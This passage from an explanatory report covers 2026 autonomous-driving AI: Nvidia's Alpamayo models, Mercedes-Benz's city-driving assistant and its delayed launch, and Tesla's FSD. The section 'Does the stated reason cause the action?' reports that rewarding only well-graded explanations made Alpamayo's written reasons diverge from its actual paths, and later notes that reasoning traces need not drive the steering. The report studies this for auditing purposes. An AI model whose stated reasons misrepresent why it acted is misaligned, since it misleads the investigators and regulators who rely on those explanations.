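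Nvidia has since reported a larger test on a web page that links to Alpamayo 1.5, with an AlpaSim score of 0.81 ± 0.01 over 910 scenarios. The margin is much narrower than in the original test, but the scenarios are different, so the rise from 0.50 does not show progress.

In November 2026, KE:SAI reported that its driving model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in Nvidia's own simulator, AlpaSim. The model has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo, and was trained in under a day on eight Nvidia H100 chips. KE:SAI was reporting on its own model and knew the simulator well as a co-organiser of the AlpaSim competition. Still, the model is too small to include a backbone like Cosmos-Reason, so a high score in AlpaSim evidently doesn't require one, though the simulator may poorly represent rare situations that need more understanding.

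### Does the stated reason cause the action?

A model like Alpamayo is appealing partly because it could let people find out why a car did something. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* argues that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend, and that regulators and courts will want such explanations. These benefits depend on the explanation reflecting why the car swerved, but a model could give a convincing explanation that is unrelated to why it chose a good path.

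Cao and colleagues measured part of this with the program that compares explanations with paths. A score of 0.62 means the explanation and path matched in 62% of cases. The experiment used the 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried different combinations of rewards. The path error is larger here than in the earlier table because it is for the model's single most likely path.

| Training | Grade for the reason (0–5) | Reason matches path | Path error | Close encounters |
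|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only good explanations, the explanations got much better but matched the model's path less often. The model's most likely path also became slightly less accurate, though anyone reading only the explanations would have thought the model had improved. Adding a reward for matching fixed this, and is the source of Nvidia's claim of 37% better consistency (from 0.62 to 0.85). With all the rewards in place, about one answer in six still failed the check. Some of those may have been explanations that the program could not interpret, which it also scored as failures.

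Even a perfect score would not show that the explanation caused the path, because the network produces both from the same images. It could detect a parked car and use that information separately to write the sentence and to steer. The program would count the two as matching even if deleting the sentence did not change the steering.

A direct test of whether the explanation affects the path would keep the images the same, change the explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "stop", and see whether the path changed. The paper reports no such test. The explanation could affect the path because the action expert has access to it, and the better paths on difficult drives are some evidence that it does. But learning to explain may have improved how the backbone processes scenes in general, which could have improved the paths even if they don't depend on the particular explanation. Running the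 trained model without its explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

*Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a January 2026 post by the user dedarrow on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests that the link between explanation and path was weak in the first public model. It reports that Alpamayo 1's explanations "frequently" contradicted its paths in AlpaSim, and that these contradictions led to collisions. In one case, the text said to move left around a parked car while the path curved right. The user saw the problem on two kinds of computer but gave no rate, so the post doesn't show how common it was.

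The likely cause, according to the post, was that Nvidia had released Alpamayo 1 without the reinforcement learning stage, in which the team had trained explanations and paths to match. The paper's model had scored 0.62 at the same stage of training, so frequent contradictions were to be expected. Anyone who downloaded the model after reading the paper's abstract could easily have thought they were getting the more consistent version. *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, a technical guide by kvynlim, reports that Nvidia added reinforcement learning with Alpamayo 1.5 in March.

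Explanations can be useful even if they do not cause the path. A car could run the same kind of check while driving and treat a mismatch as a warning, and the paper mentions safety cross-checks as a possible use. In court or in a crash investigation, though, the explanation would be much weaker evidence than it appears, because it would show only what the model output before the crash. Investigators would need other tests to establish why the car moved as it did.

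### Later versions

Nvidia has since released both a much larger model and a much smaller one.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | Research, and teaching smaller models |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Research, and teaching smaller models |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Teaching smaller models, labelling data |
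| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Running in the car |

Nvidia (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 1 June, together with AlpaGym, a system for reinforcement learning in simulation. In AlpaGym, the model drives and is trained on what happens as a result, whereas in the 2025 experiments it received a score for a path it proposed. By the time of the announcement, developers had downloaded the Alpamayo models more than 400,000 times, according to Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026). The download count doesn't show how many carmakers are building on the models.

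Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August. The model's description on Hugging Face, *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), lists a backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action expert of 2 billion. Besides planning a path, the model can answer questions about a scene, locate objects in images and label recordings.

The licence was a bigger change for carmakers than the model's size. Nvidia released the weights under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation. Companies can train the model further or distil a smaller one from it, and distribute the results commercially without asking Nvidia. *Nvidia opens Alpamayo 2 Super for self-driving use* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia was extending the same approach to the rest of the family, which it had previously offered for research and development. Carmakers could now legally put a model derived from Alpamayo into a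 product, which they could not do in January.

In *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*, van Weelie (2026) reported that the model scored 79.2 on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, and came first among nearly 40 models. The version of Cosmos-Reason in the 2025 paper had scored 66.2, compared with 59.6 for OpenAI's older GPT-4V. This is clear progress in describing and interpreting traffic. However, LingoQA doesn't involve any driving, so the score doesn't show how much a large backbone helps on the road, a question raised by KE:SAI's small model.

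In August, Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the family, still described the models only as teachers. Alpamayo 2 Edge followed in November, designed to run on Nvidia's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, according to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). It uses cameras all around the car and produces an explanation only when the situation calls for one. The 2025 paper had named such selective explanation as future work. Skipping explanations saves computing time, 70% of which went to the explanation in that paper's timings, but it also leaves much of the car's routine driving without a written reason.

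On Thor, Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera images to a path. A car at motorway speed, about 30 m/s, travels five or six metres in that time. Edge is slower than both the 2025 result of 99 milliseconds and the 100 milliseconds that Cao and colleagues described as the typical limit for driving in real time. The 2025 test used a workstation card, which shortened the time, and a different camera set-up, so the comparison doesn't show that the new model is less efficient.

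Nvidia also reported that training in simulation with AlpaGym improved Edge's simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version of the same model without that training. The figure doesn't compare Edge with other companies' systems.

Nvidia built a separate model, AlpaJudge, to grade the explanations and calibrated it against human judgments. Developers can use it to select training examples or to reward good explanations during reinforcement learning. It should grade better than the general-purpose models the team used in 2025. But it grades the quality of the reasoning, and the 2025 experiment showed that rewarding quality alone can make explanations match the driving less often. Developers who use AlpaJudge would still need to check the explanations against the paths.

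## What runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and has it reached buyers?

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs DRIVE AV on an older computer than the one Nvidia designed Alpamayo 2 Edge for. In early December 2026, ordinary buyers in the United States and Germany were still waiting for the city-driving function, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, eleven months after Nvidia presented it in Las Vegas.

### Two sets of driving software

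DRIVE AV runs an end-to-end model and a classical system at the same time. Nvidia assigns the "core driving" to the end-to-end model, while the classical system adds redundancy and guardrails.

A diagram in Nvidia's (2025) product brief for Halos, its vehicle safety system, gives the clearest account of how the two produce a single path. Safety guardrails sit between the driving software and the car's controls, so the end-to-end model proposes a path but does not steer the car directly. The guardrails pass on either a "Validated E2E Plan", which is a path from the model that has passed the checks, or a "Fallback Plan".

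Nvidia's Ali Kani gave an example to Ksenia Se of the AI newsletter Turing Post during a ride in San Francisco. American drivers can generally turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. The end-to-end model might find a gap in traffic and propose the turn. If the classical system has detected a "no right on red" sign, it blocks the turn.

The classical system also predicts collisions, and engineers can change its rules for each country. In Germany, for example, a city may switch off traffic lights at night, and drivers then follow the signs at the junction. Engineers can write such a rule and test it directly, whereas with a trained network they would have to add examples and then check whether it had learned the rule.

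Nvidia's staff have given different descriptions of how the car chooses between paths. At CES, Jensen Huang described an evaluator that checks confidence, as TechInformed also reported. Sarah Tariq, Nvidia's head of autonomous driving software, described something more like a comparison. She said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).

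In a third description, from Quartz, the system runs ten quick simulations of what could happen next, and the car commits to a move when eight show that it is safe. All three accounts could describe parts of one procedure, in which the model tests its own proposal before the guardrails check it. But Nvidia has not disclosed how the evaluator measures confidence or how often the classical system takes over, and the word "usually" is the only public indication of how much of the driving the end-to-end model does.

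A second system can only block dangers it detects itself. Both systems also depend on the same car's sensors, so dirt on a camera could affect both. Guardrails that are too sensitive may make the car brake for no reason. Se felt a little of this "ghost braking" on the ride, though the end-to-end model could equally have caused it.

Hogan thought that surrounding the AI with fixed rules was the right way for carmakers to start, but was unsure whether this approach could keep up with systems that rely on a neural network alone. The rules make some failures much less likely, but they help little in situations that no rule covers, where the car still depends on the quality of the trained model.

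The CLA has to handle unfamiliar scenes with the model and rules already on board. Engineers use Nvidia's Omniverse simulator in the data centre to test software before they install it in cars. Some descriptions of the software are misleading on this point. Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever* says that if a circus bear walked a cat on roller skates in front of the car, the CLA would use Omniverse to match the scene with something familiar "in real time".

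It is still unclear how much of Alpamayo the CLA contains. Nvidia's DRIVE AV product page now places Alpamayo in the end-to-end half of the software, but the page covers everything from Level 2++ to Level 4 and does not single out the CLA. Se reported that Nvidia distils a larger teacher model into a smaller one for the car.

### Who built and tested it

Nvidia built the driving, parking and active safety software with help from Mercedes-Benz, and both companies test it, according to Quartz. Huang estimated that the work took several thousand people and at least five years, Constellation Research reported. Nvidia's Xinzhou Wu told Quartz that 2,000 graphics processors ran a million simulated tests a day, drawn from 100,000 scenarios.

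Nvidia reported on its blog that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, certified Nvidia's process for protecting its car products from hackers. These assessments are evidence of careful engineering, but they don't measure how often a driver has to take over in city traffic.

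The CLA's best-known award comes from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, which tested 49 models in 2025 and gave the CLA the highest overall score. Euro NCAP examines crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. Nvidia's software contributed to the score, but Euro NCAP did not rate the car's ability to drive itself from one address to another.

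### Sensors and computer

MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO uses 27 sensors: ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. The cameras provide most of the detail. Mercedes-Benz told Hogan that radar should help in heavy fog and at night, and ultrasonic sensors measure short distances, which is useful for parking. The CLA has no lidar.

Mercedes-Benz says the car's computer performs up to 254 trillion operations per second. Some reports in January gave a higher number. Particle's *Mercedes to Launch Supervised City-Driving Assist in U.S. This Year*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, listed up to 508 trillion, along with about 30 sensors.

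The larger figure is exactly twice the smaller one, so it is probably for a computer with two of Nvidia's Orin chips. Quartz and RoboHorizon reported that the demonstration car had one Orin. Mercedes-Benz also gives 254 trillion in its factsheet on the car's operating system and repeated the number in November, so that is the correct figure for the system it is preparing to sell.

Orin is cheap enough for a family car but limits the size of the AI model. Kani told Quartz that a Level 4 car would need more computing power and more sensors, including lidar. Mercedes-Benz therefore can't make today's CLA driverless with a software update alone.

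### What the driver still has to do

The driver sets a destination in the Mercedes-Benz navigation system and presses a button on the steering wheel, and the car then follows the route. As with any Level 2 system, the driver has to watch the road throughout.

In the city, the driver must also keep hold of the wheel. Taking the hands off the wheel lengthens a driver's reaction time. *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets* quotes Lucas Bolster, who manages assisted and automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, as saying the company did not see "a good safety case" for hands-free driving in cities.

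In Hogan's experience, the car enforced the hands-on rule less strictly than the company's explanation implies. A camera watches the driver, and Hogan often went about five minutes without a reminder when the traffic was manageable. When a reminder did come, a light touch was enough to satisfy the system. This suggests that the car mostly checks whether the driver is paying attention.

The driver of a CLA can steer a little while the assistance is on, and the system carries on from the new position. Mercedes-Benz calls this "cooperative steering". In many driver-assistance systems, a firm movement of the wheel switches the assistance off. When Bierenkoven thought the car was driving too close to the oncoming lane on a street with parked cars on both sides, a gentle nudge moved it over, and it stayed there.

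Drivers can also ask for a lane change with the indicator. According to SlashGear's *Mercedes' New CLA Makes Tesla Autopilot Look Dated*, pressing the brake pedal at a standstill leaves the system on, but tapping it while the car is moving switches the system off. Drivers will have to learn this difference, because after braking for a hazard they are driving without the system's help.

George had found supervising FSD more tiring than ordinary driving, and doubted that supervising a car in a city is restful. Bolster answered that supervised driving helps most in an unfamiliar city, where the driver would otherwise have to look for the right lane while watching traffic. This benefit is real for people who travel, but narrower than the word "self-driving" suggests.

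### How it drove in tests

Reporters first rode as passengers, with company staff at the wheel. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz let them drive. The table lists the San Francisco trips reported in the most detail.

| Reporter | When | At the wheel | Length | Takeovers and faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | Published in January | Mercedes-Benz employee | A "short loop" in evening traffic | Some trouble with a double-parked car |
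| Edmunds | Before release | Member of the development team | About 50 minutes | One takeover, when a car cut in close to the front bumper |
| Quartz | January | Company driver | Almost an hour | None mentioned |
| Bierenkoven | November | The reporter | 45 minutes | One takeover, at roadworks by a four-way stop |
| Hogan | November | The reporter | 25 minutes | An odd lane change during a left turn |

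The Edmunds route followed the Embarcadero along the waterfront, went through North Beach and Fort Mason, and returned through Japantown and Nob Hill. The car braked for jaywalkers and for vehicles darting out of parking spaces. It also crossed into the opposite lane to pass a double-parked car, after determining that an approaching car was far enough away. Quartz took a similar route from the Ferry Building, along the Embarcadero and up the hills of Fillmore Street.

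On the November drive, Bierenkoven's car handled a double-parked truck while traffic was coming the other way, and a scooter rider who shot out in front of it at a junction, but it could not find its way through the roadworks. Hogan's shorter loop began in the Financial District. Before a left turn, his car began moving from the leftmost of two left-turn lanes into the other because it would need that lane a few blocks later. The car signalled properly and Hogan believed the move was legal, but most drivers would have waited.

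Opinions differed on how assertively the car drove. Se found it too polite, and early in the year the German technology site ComputerBase found that it waited longer than necessary and left gaps unused. By November, several journalists told Bierenkoven that it was too aggressive at junctions, creeping up to lights and accelerating hard. Engineers said they had made some of these choices so the car would not seem "stuck", and the company was working on calmer and bolder driving modes.

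ComputerBase also tried the system in Berlin in October, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*. It handled cargo bikes, manoeuvring trucks and the yellow lane markings of a construction site without needing intervention. However, it once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car. This was probably the most serious fault in any of these reports, but a count of takeovers would miss it because the driver did not take over.

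The Edmunds, Quartz and Bierenkoven trips total about two and a half hours, with two reported takeovers. That is far too little driving to calculate a reliable takeover rate, and the companies chose the routes. Kani admitted that Nvidia's engineers had also worked on the hardest parts of the January route beforehand. Still, two takeovers in that much city driving are acceptable with an attentive driver but would not be in a driverless car.

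Mercedes-Benz also paid the travel costs behind much of the November coverage. Hogan disclosed that the company covered airfare, lodging and meals and provided the cars. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, also travelled at the company's expense, but wrote that parts of the drive showed why it was wise to keep the human responsible. Free travel does not make these reports false, and their writers did describe faults, but nobody outside the two companies had yet published a long test on roads the tester chose.

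Auto Bild's *Mercedes MB.Drive im Test* reports that its drives at the November event were not in a CLA but in a GLC, an SUV, in the city and the larger GLS on the motorway. The results are still relevant to the CLA because the cars share software and sensor types, but engineers have to adjust the system to each model's size, weight and camera positions.

### From "this year" to 2027

Mercedes-Benz's January press release promised an American launch in 2026 but gave few details, as Kelley Blue Book's *Mercedes Unveils Partial Self-Driving on City Streets* noted. On 22 May, the company said in *Point-to-point navigation* (2026) that the function would be available in selected German cities by the end of 2026 and across the country by early 2027. CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* named Stuttgart and Munich as the first cities.

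By October, the German launch had become smaller. La Rocco reported that selected customers in the two cities would get early access at the end of the year, and that other buyers could order the system from the first half of 2027. The American plan followed on 16 November, DeMattia reported in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. It would also begin with early access for selected customers, in California.

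| Date of statement | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Launch later in 2026 | No date |
| 22 May 2026 | No new date | Selected cities by the end of 2026, whole country by early 2027 |
| October 2026 | No new date | Early access in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026, orders from the first half of 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | Early access for selected Californians in December, rest of the country in spring 2027 | No new date |
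| Company web page, updated November 2026 | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |

Langness gave a later date for the whole United States, the end of 2027. This conflicts with the company's page and the other reports from the same event, which give a spring date. Langness's date may be a mistake, or it may refer to the end of a gradual release across all models.

The early access programme lets Mercedes-Benz provide the system to some customers in 2026, so the company could argue that it kept its January promise. But a customer who bought a CLA in January expecting to use the system that year would get what was promised only if they lived in California and the company selected them. Owners and lessees of the electric CLA and GLC, the S-Class, the GLE and the GLS can qualify.

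Mercedes-Benz has not given a reason for the later dates in these statements. In May, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company was working closely with Germany's transport ministry and the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the authority that approves cars there. German approval could have affected the schedule in Germany but would not explain the American one.

Unfinished engineering is a more likely cause in the United States, though the evidence is circumstantial. Kani and Se discussed faults that included ghost braking, awkward behaviour at stop signs and hesitant lane changes in dense traffic. Some junctions and roadworks were still difficult in the November drives. Mercedes-Benz had also extended the launch from the CLA to several other models, so there were more cars to test.

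Edmunds came to a very different view after a 50-minute ride, calling the system "ready to push live". Mercedes-Benz, which knew far more about the software's failures, kept working on it for most of another year.

### Was it already on sale in America?

Several publications wrote that the system had already reached American customers. CleanTechnica reported this in January, and La Rocco described the German launch in October as following one in North America. CBT News reported that a "limited version" with steering, lane-change and parking assistance was available on the CLA for $1,950.

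The $1,950 package is a different, simpler system called MB.DRIVE ASSIST. It keeps the car centred in its lane and changes lanes when the driver taps the indicator, according to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE* (2026). It does not follow a route through a city. Cars.com's *2026 Mercedes-Benz CLA 250+ CLA 250+ specs & colors* lists it at $1,950 and MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO separately at $3,950. The options on a 2027 CLA that Consumer Reports borrowed also included "MB.Drive assist" at $1,950.

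The similar names probably caused much of the confusion. Mercedes-Benz added to it in May by announcing that the technology would come to Germany "alongside China and the United States", which readers could easily take to mean that Americans already had it.

Edmunds explained that the $3,950 package was on the option list before its main function worked, so the listed price is not evidence of a working product. The price may not be final, since Hogan reported in November that the company had yet to announce prices for the 2027 launch.

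Owners whose cars have the right hardware can add the function later as a download, but others may never be able to buy it. Pavlov reported in *The New CLA EQ Lands With a Catch*, an article on a small car news site, that early examples of the CLA, the electric GLC and the electric C-Class had eight cameras instead of ten and lacked the necessary wiring and control electronics, and that Mercedes-Benz would not retrofit them.

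Pavlov's report is the only detailed account of this restriction, but other evidence makes it plausible. Mercedes-Benz writes that its cars have "up to" ten cameras, depending on the market and equipment, and Hogan reported that the electric GLC needs hardware that isn't standard. In the United States, Edmunds found ten cameras on every CLA. The restriction therefore seems to vary by country and model, so a buyer would need to check a particular car's equipment.

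### Momenta, Wayve and the end of Drive Pilot

The Chinese version of MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO uses software from Momenta, in which Mercedes-Benz has been an investor since 2017. By November 2026, Mercedes-Benz had added a third supplier, the British company Wayve, whose AI driving software will provide assistance on city streets and motorways in a new Mercedes-Benz model. Mercedes-Benz still calls Nvidia its "first strategic partner" in automated driving, and the two are working on later systems together, but Nvidia will have to compete for a place in future Mercedes-Benz cars.

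Mercedes-Benz left its more advanced system, Drive Pilot, out of the facelifted S-Class and chose the new MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO instead. Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system for the S-Class and the electric EQS that let drivers look away from the road under certain conditions. In the United States, it worked only in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. In Germany, the limit was 95 km/h.

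The company gave WardsAuto two reasons: certifying a Level 3 system state by state was complicated, and customers got too little value from a function that let drivers look away only in slow traffic on certain motorways. Bierenkoven reported that the company later said it had come to "regret" rushing Level 3.

Mercedes-Benz still plans a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph. To build it, the company would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and electrical power so the car could stay in control if a part failed. The current system lacks a full set of these backups and relies on the driver.

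Until then, Mercedes-Benz will offer Americans hands-free driving on approved motorways at up to 85 mph, also from spring 2027. That function is Level 2 as well, so drivers can let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving on a small number of roads, but the systems replacing it, which assist on many more roads, leave that responsibility with the driver.

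## How does Tesla's Full Self-Driving work, and how far did it get in 2026?

Tesla owners use FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system like the one Mercedes-Benz was preparing. Tesla also runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers and, in most of their cities, have no human supervisor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has said that the same neural networks power both. By December 2026, the supervised system had driven more than 10 billion miles and the robotaxis about 10 million miles.

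### One network from the cameras to the wheel

FSD takes in video from seven or eight cameras, depending on the car, as well as speed and other motion data, sound, a map and the route. A single network turns these inputs into the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy (2025) explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer vision conference, that Tesla previously used separate stages because they were easier to debug.

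Tesla switched to a network trained on human driving partly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the better choice depends on the speed and the situation. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and the car goes around it because the road ahead is visibly empty. A simple rule against entering the oncoming lane would have sent it through the water. A network can learn this trade-off from human driving without engineers having to assign a numerical weight to each consideration.

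Elluswamy also gave an example of the information that separate stages can lose. In one clip, FSD waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. In another, it backed up and drove around geese that were standing in the road. A label such as "birds on the road" would omit the difference. A single network also takes the same time over every decision, while traditional code can take longer in complicated scenes.

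In the June 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) still spoke as if every other company used the modular approach. That was out of date, since Nvidia's DRIVE AV also uses an end-to-end model for the core driving. The clearer difference between the two companies is that DRIVE AV has a classical system that checks its model, while Elluswamy described no such system at Tesla in either talk.

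The network has an enormous amount of input to deal with. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces a post in which Elluswamy did the sum for seven cameras, each recording 36 images of 5 million pixels every second, with a memory of 30 seconds. If one token covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, that makes

7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens.

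Sound and motion data add little to this, so Elluswamy rounded up generously to reach his total of 2 billion. He later called the figure an illustration rather than the actual configuration. Nvidia's researchers used 160 tokens per image in their main experiments with Alpamayo.

The network has to turn all this into two numbers. It can learn false connections, because many things in a video happen to coincide with braking, such as tree branches shaking in the wind, an example Elluswamy gave. Tesla's main remedy is to train on so many different situations that accidental connections no longer hold. Nvidia dealt with a similar problem by labelling the causes of each decision.

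### The computer in the car

Tesla's current in-car computer, AI4, has two of its own chips, with separate power supplies and sensor connections. Each chip runs a copy of the network and checks the other. Elluswamy said Tesla also uses the two together for "higher levels of intelligence" when both are working. If one fails, the other is supposed to keep the car driving safely.

This redundancy protects a robotaxi if a chip fails, which matters when nobody can take the wheel. It protects much less against bad driving decisions, because two copies of the same network will usually make the same mistake. Nvidia's classical system has many limits, but it fails in different ways from the model it checks. Elluswamy did not explain how much ability a car loses when it goes from two chips to one.

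Many older Teslas have the previous computer, AI3, which is too weak for the full software. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes "FSD v14 lite", a version for these cars that Tesla distilled from the AI4 version. Nvidia recommends the same technique to carmakers, but Tesla distilled its own model for its own cars. The lite version can park at the destination and offers a choice of driving styles. It reached American owners in the second quarter and South Korean owners in July.

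Tesla introduced the AI3 computer in 2019 and promised that software updates would make cars with it fully self-driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that executives passed over a shareholder question about upgrades for these cars in October, although it was among the five most popular. On the same call, Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' own cars for 2027.

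### Choosing what to learn from

Elluswamy has called Tesla's supply of driving recordings a "Niagara Falls of data", according to the news site Teslarati. The fleet drives about 4.4 million hours, or 500 years, every day. At that rate, it takes less than half an hour to match the 80,000 hours Nvidia used to train Alpamayo 1.

The comparison flatters Tesla, since it cannot store most of this driving and would not want to. Much of it is uneventful motorway travel. Elluswamy listed several ways of finding the useful parts:

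- Engineers set explicit triggers for particular events.
- Small neural networks look for specific kinds of scene.
- Software compares what the driving model predicted with what actually happened.

The last method can find situations that nobody thought to look for. If the model predicted that the car would carry on but the driver braked hard, the model probably missed something, and the clip is worth keeping. The method also works while people drive by hand, so owners who never use FSD can still contribute clips.

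Elluswamy's best example of the result is a video in which a car ahead loses control in the wet. The car is sliding away from the Tesla's path, so a system that only projected its motion forward would predict no collision. FSD was already braking fairly hard, at about 4 m/s², before the car hit the barrier and bounced back. Elluswamy also said that Tesla had no Chinese data when it first released the software in China, but that the software still handled narrow mountain roads and backed up to let other cars pass. Both examples are impressive, but Tesla chose the clips, and they don't show how often the system performs this well.

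Training on the selected clips still takes a lot of computing power. By mid-2026 the company had two training centres in Texas, with more than 205 megawatts between them, though the newer one also trains Tesla's humanoid robots.

### Looking inside the network

A single network that turns camera images directly into steering is hard to debug because there is no intermediate list of objects for an engineer to read. Tesla addresses this with a network that can also mark vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, build a three-dimensional model of the scene, and answer questions in plain language.

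For the three-dimensional model, Tesla uses a version of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs so that a viewer can see it from new angles. The usual method needs pictures from widely spaced positions and can take tens of minutes. A car mostly moves forward in a line, so its pictures are poorly suited to this method, and the reconstruction fails when the viewer moves to the side. Tesla's network produces the blobs directly in about 220 milliseconds. If a car parks too close to its neighbour, engineers can use the model to check whether the car had the neighbour's position wrong.

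The language output resembles Alpamayo's written reasons. In one demonstration, the model inferred that cones had closed the road and the car needed another route. Elluswamy wrote in his post that a smaller version of the reasoning model was already running in FSD v14 in 2025. He said the car could reason at length when necessary and otherwise generate driving commands directly to save time. Nvidia adopted the same idea in Alpamayo 2 Edge a year later.

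Elluswamy also said that checking these traces lets Tesla "make guarantees" about rare situations. That claim is too strong, because the steering does not have to depend on the traces, just as Alpamayo's path does not have to depend on its written reasons. The traces are still useful for finding faults, but Elluswamy gave no figures on how often they disagree with the driving.

### Testing in a learned simulator

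Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part, since a model that does well on recordings may still drive badly.

Tesla therefore trained a second network to act as a simulator. The driving network takes in a scene and produces an action, while the simulator takes in past scenes and an action and produces the next scene, as video from all eight cameras. Tesla then runs the two in a loop. If the driving network steers left, the simulator generates the resulting view, and the driving network uses that view to choose its next action. Even bad driving is useful for training the simulator, which has to predict what happens after a mistake.

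Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures. In one case, FSD passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. They gave newer software the same opening seconds, and it moved over much earlier. They can also change a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in while leaving the rest of the traffic unchanged. With less computing per image, the simulator runs fast enough for a person to drive in it, and Tesla showed a session of more than six minutes.

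Researchers outside Tesla have also used this approach. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system trained inside a simulator of this kind. The weakness of the approach is that the simulator and the driving network learn from the same recordings. If those recordings include too few examples of, say, a flooded underpass, the simulator may generate something plausible but wrong, and the driving network may still pass the test. Tesla would need to show that simulated results predict real ones, but Elluswamy's talks don't compare the two.

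### Are cameras enough?

"Camera-only" means the car detects other road users with cameras and has no radar or lidar. The term is slightly misleading because FSD also uses sound, maps and motion sensors. Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

The argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, on roads designed for it, and that drivers who misjudge a junction have usually seen enough to judge it correctly. On this view, money is better spent on software that interprets images than on laser sensors. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, which is how Tesla gets its data, and Elluswamy's stated aim is a system that is affordable everywhere. Elon Musk has also said that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to rely on when they disagree.

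Most of this is right, though incomplete, and the video of the skidding car supports it. Predicting a bounce made the difference there, and a precise distance measurement would not have provided that prediction.

The best argument for adding other kinds of sensors, even if cameras are good, is that different sensors fail at different times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cameras and lidar each miss a certain kind of obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If the failures were independent, both would miss it only once in 100 million. Real failures are not fully independent, because heavy rain affects both sensors. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something will also brake unnecessarily more often. Even so, a modest amount of independence could remove most of the misses. A fourth front camera would not do the same, because low sun would blind it along with the others.

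This matters much more without a driver, because in a supervised car a person's eyes act as a kind of second system. Nvidia makes roughly the same distinction, with no lidar in the Level 2 CLA and plans to include it at Level 4.

Elluswamy showed a Tesla driving through dense fog in June and said it was no problem, but one good drive is little evidence of how safely FSD handles poor visibility. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Those cars ran older software, and Tesla's robotaxis have since shown that a car with only cameras can carry passengers without a supervisor on board. Tesla has so far published too little data on crashes per mile to show whether such a car is as safe as one with lidar.

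### Supervised FSD at the end of 2026

Tesla began distributing FSD v15 on the weekend of 21 November, so most of the year's evidence comes from v14. *Tesla convierte FSD v15 en algo parecido a GTA 6* (Delgado, 2026) reported that v15 changes both the driving model and how the car's screen shows its surroundings, and that Musk was promising a bigger release in December.

Full Self-Driving was available in the United States, Canada, Mexico, South Korea, Australia and, in part, China before it reached the European Union. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and need no advance permission for a Level 2 system, but European countries have to approve it. The Netherlands did so in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed by July. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reported that Croatia, Slovenia, Czechia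 and Slovakia brought the total to nine in the third quarter. By then, more than 100,000 Europeans had used the system over more than 160 million kilometres.

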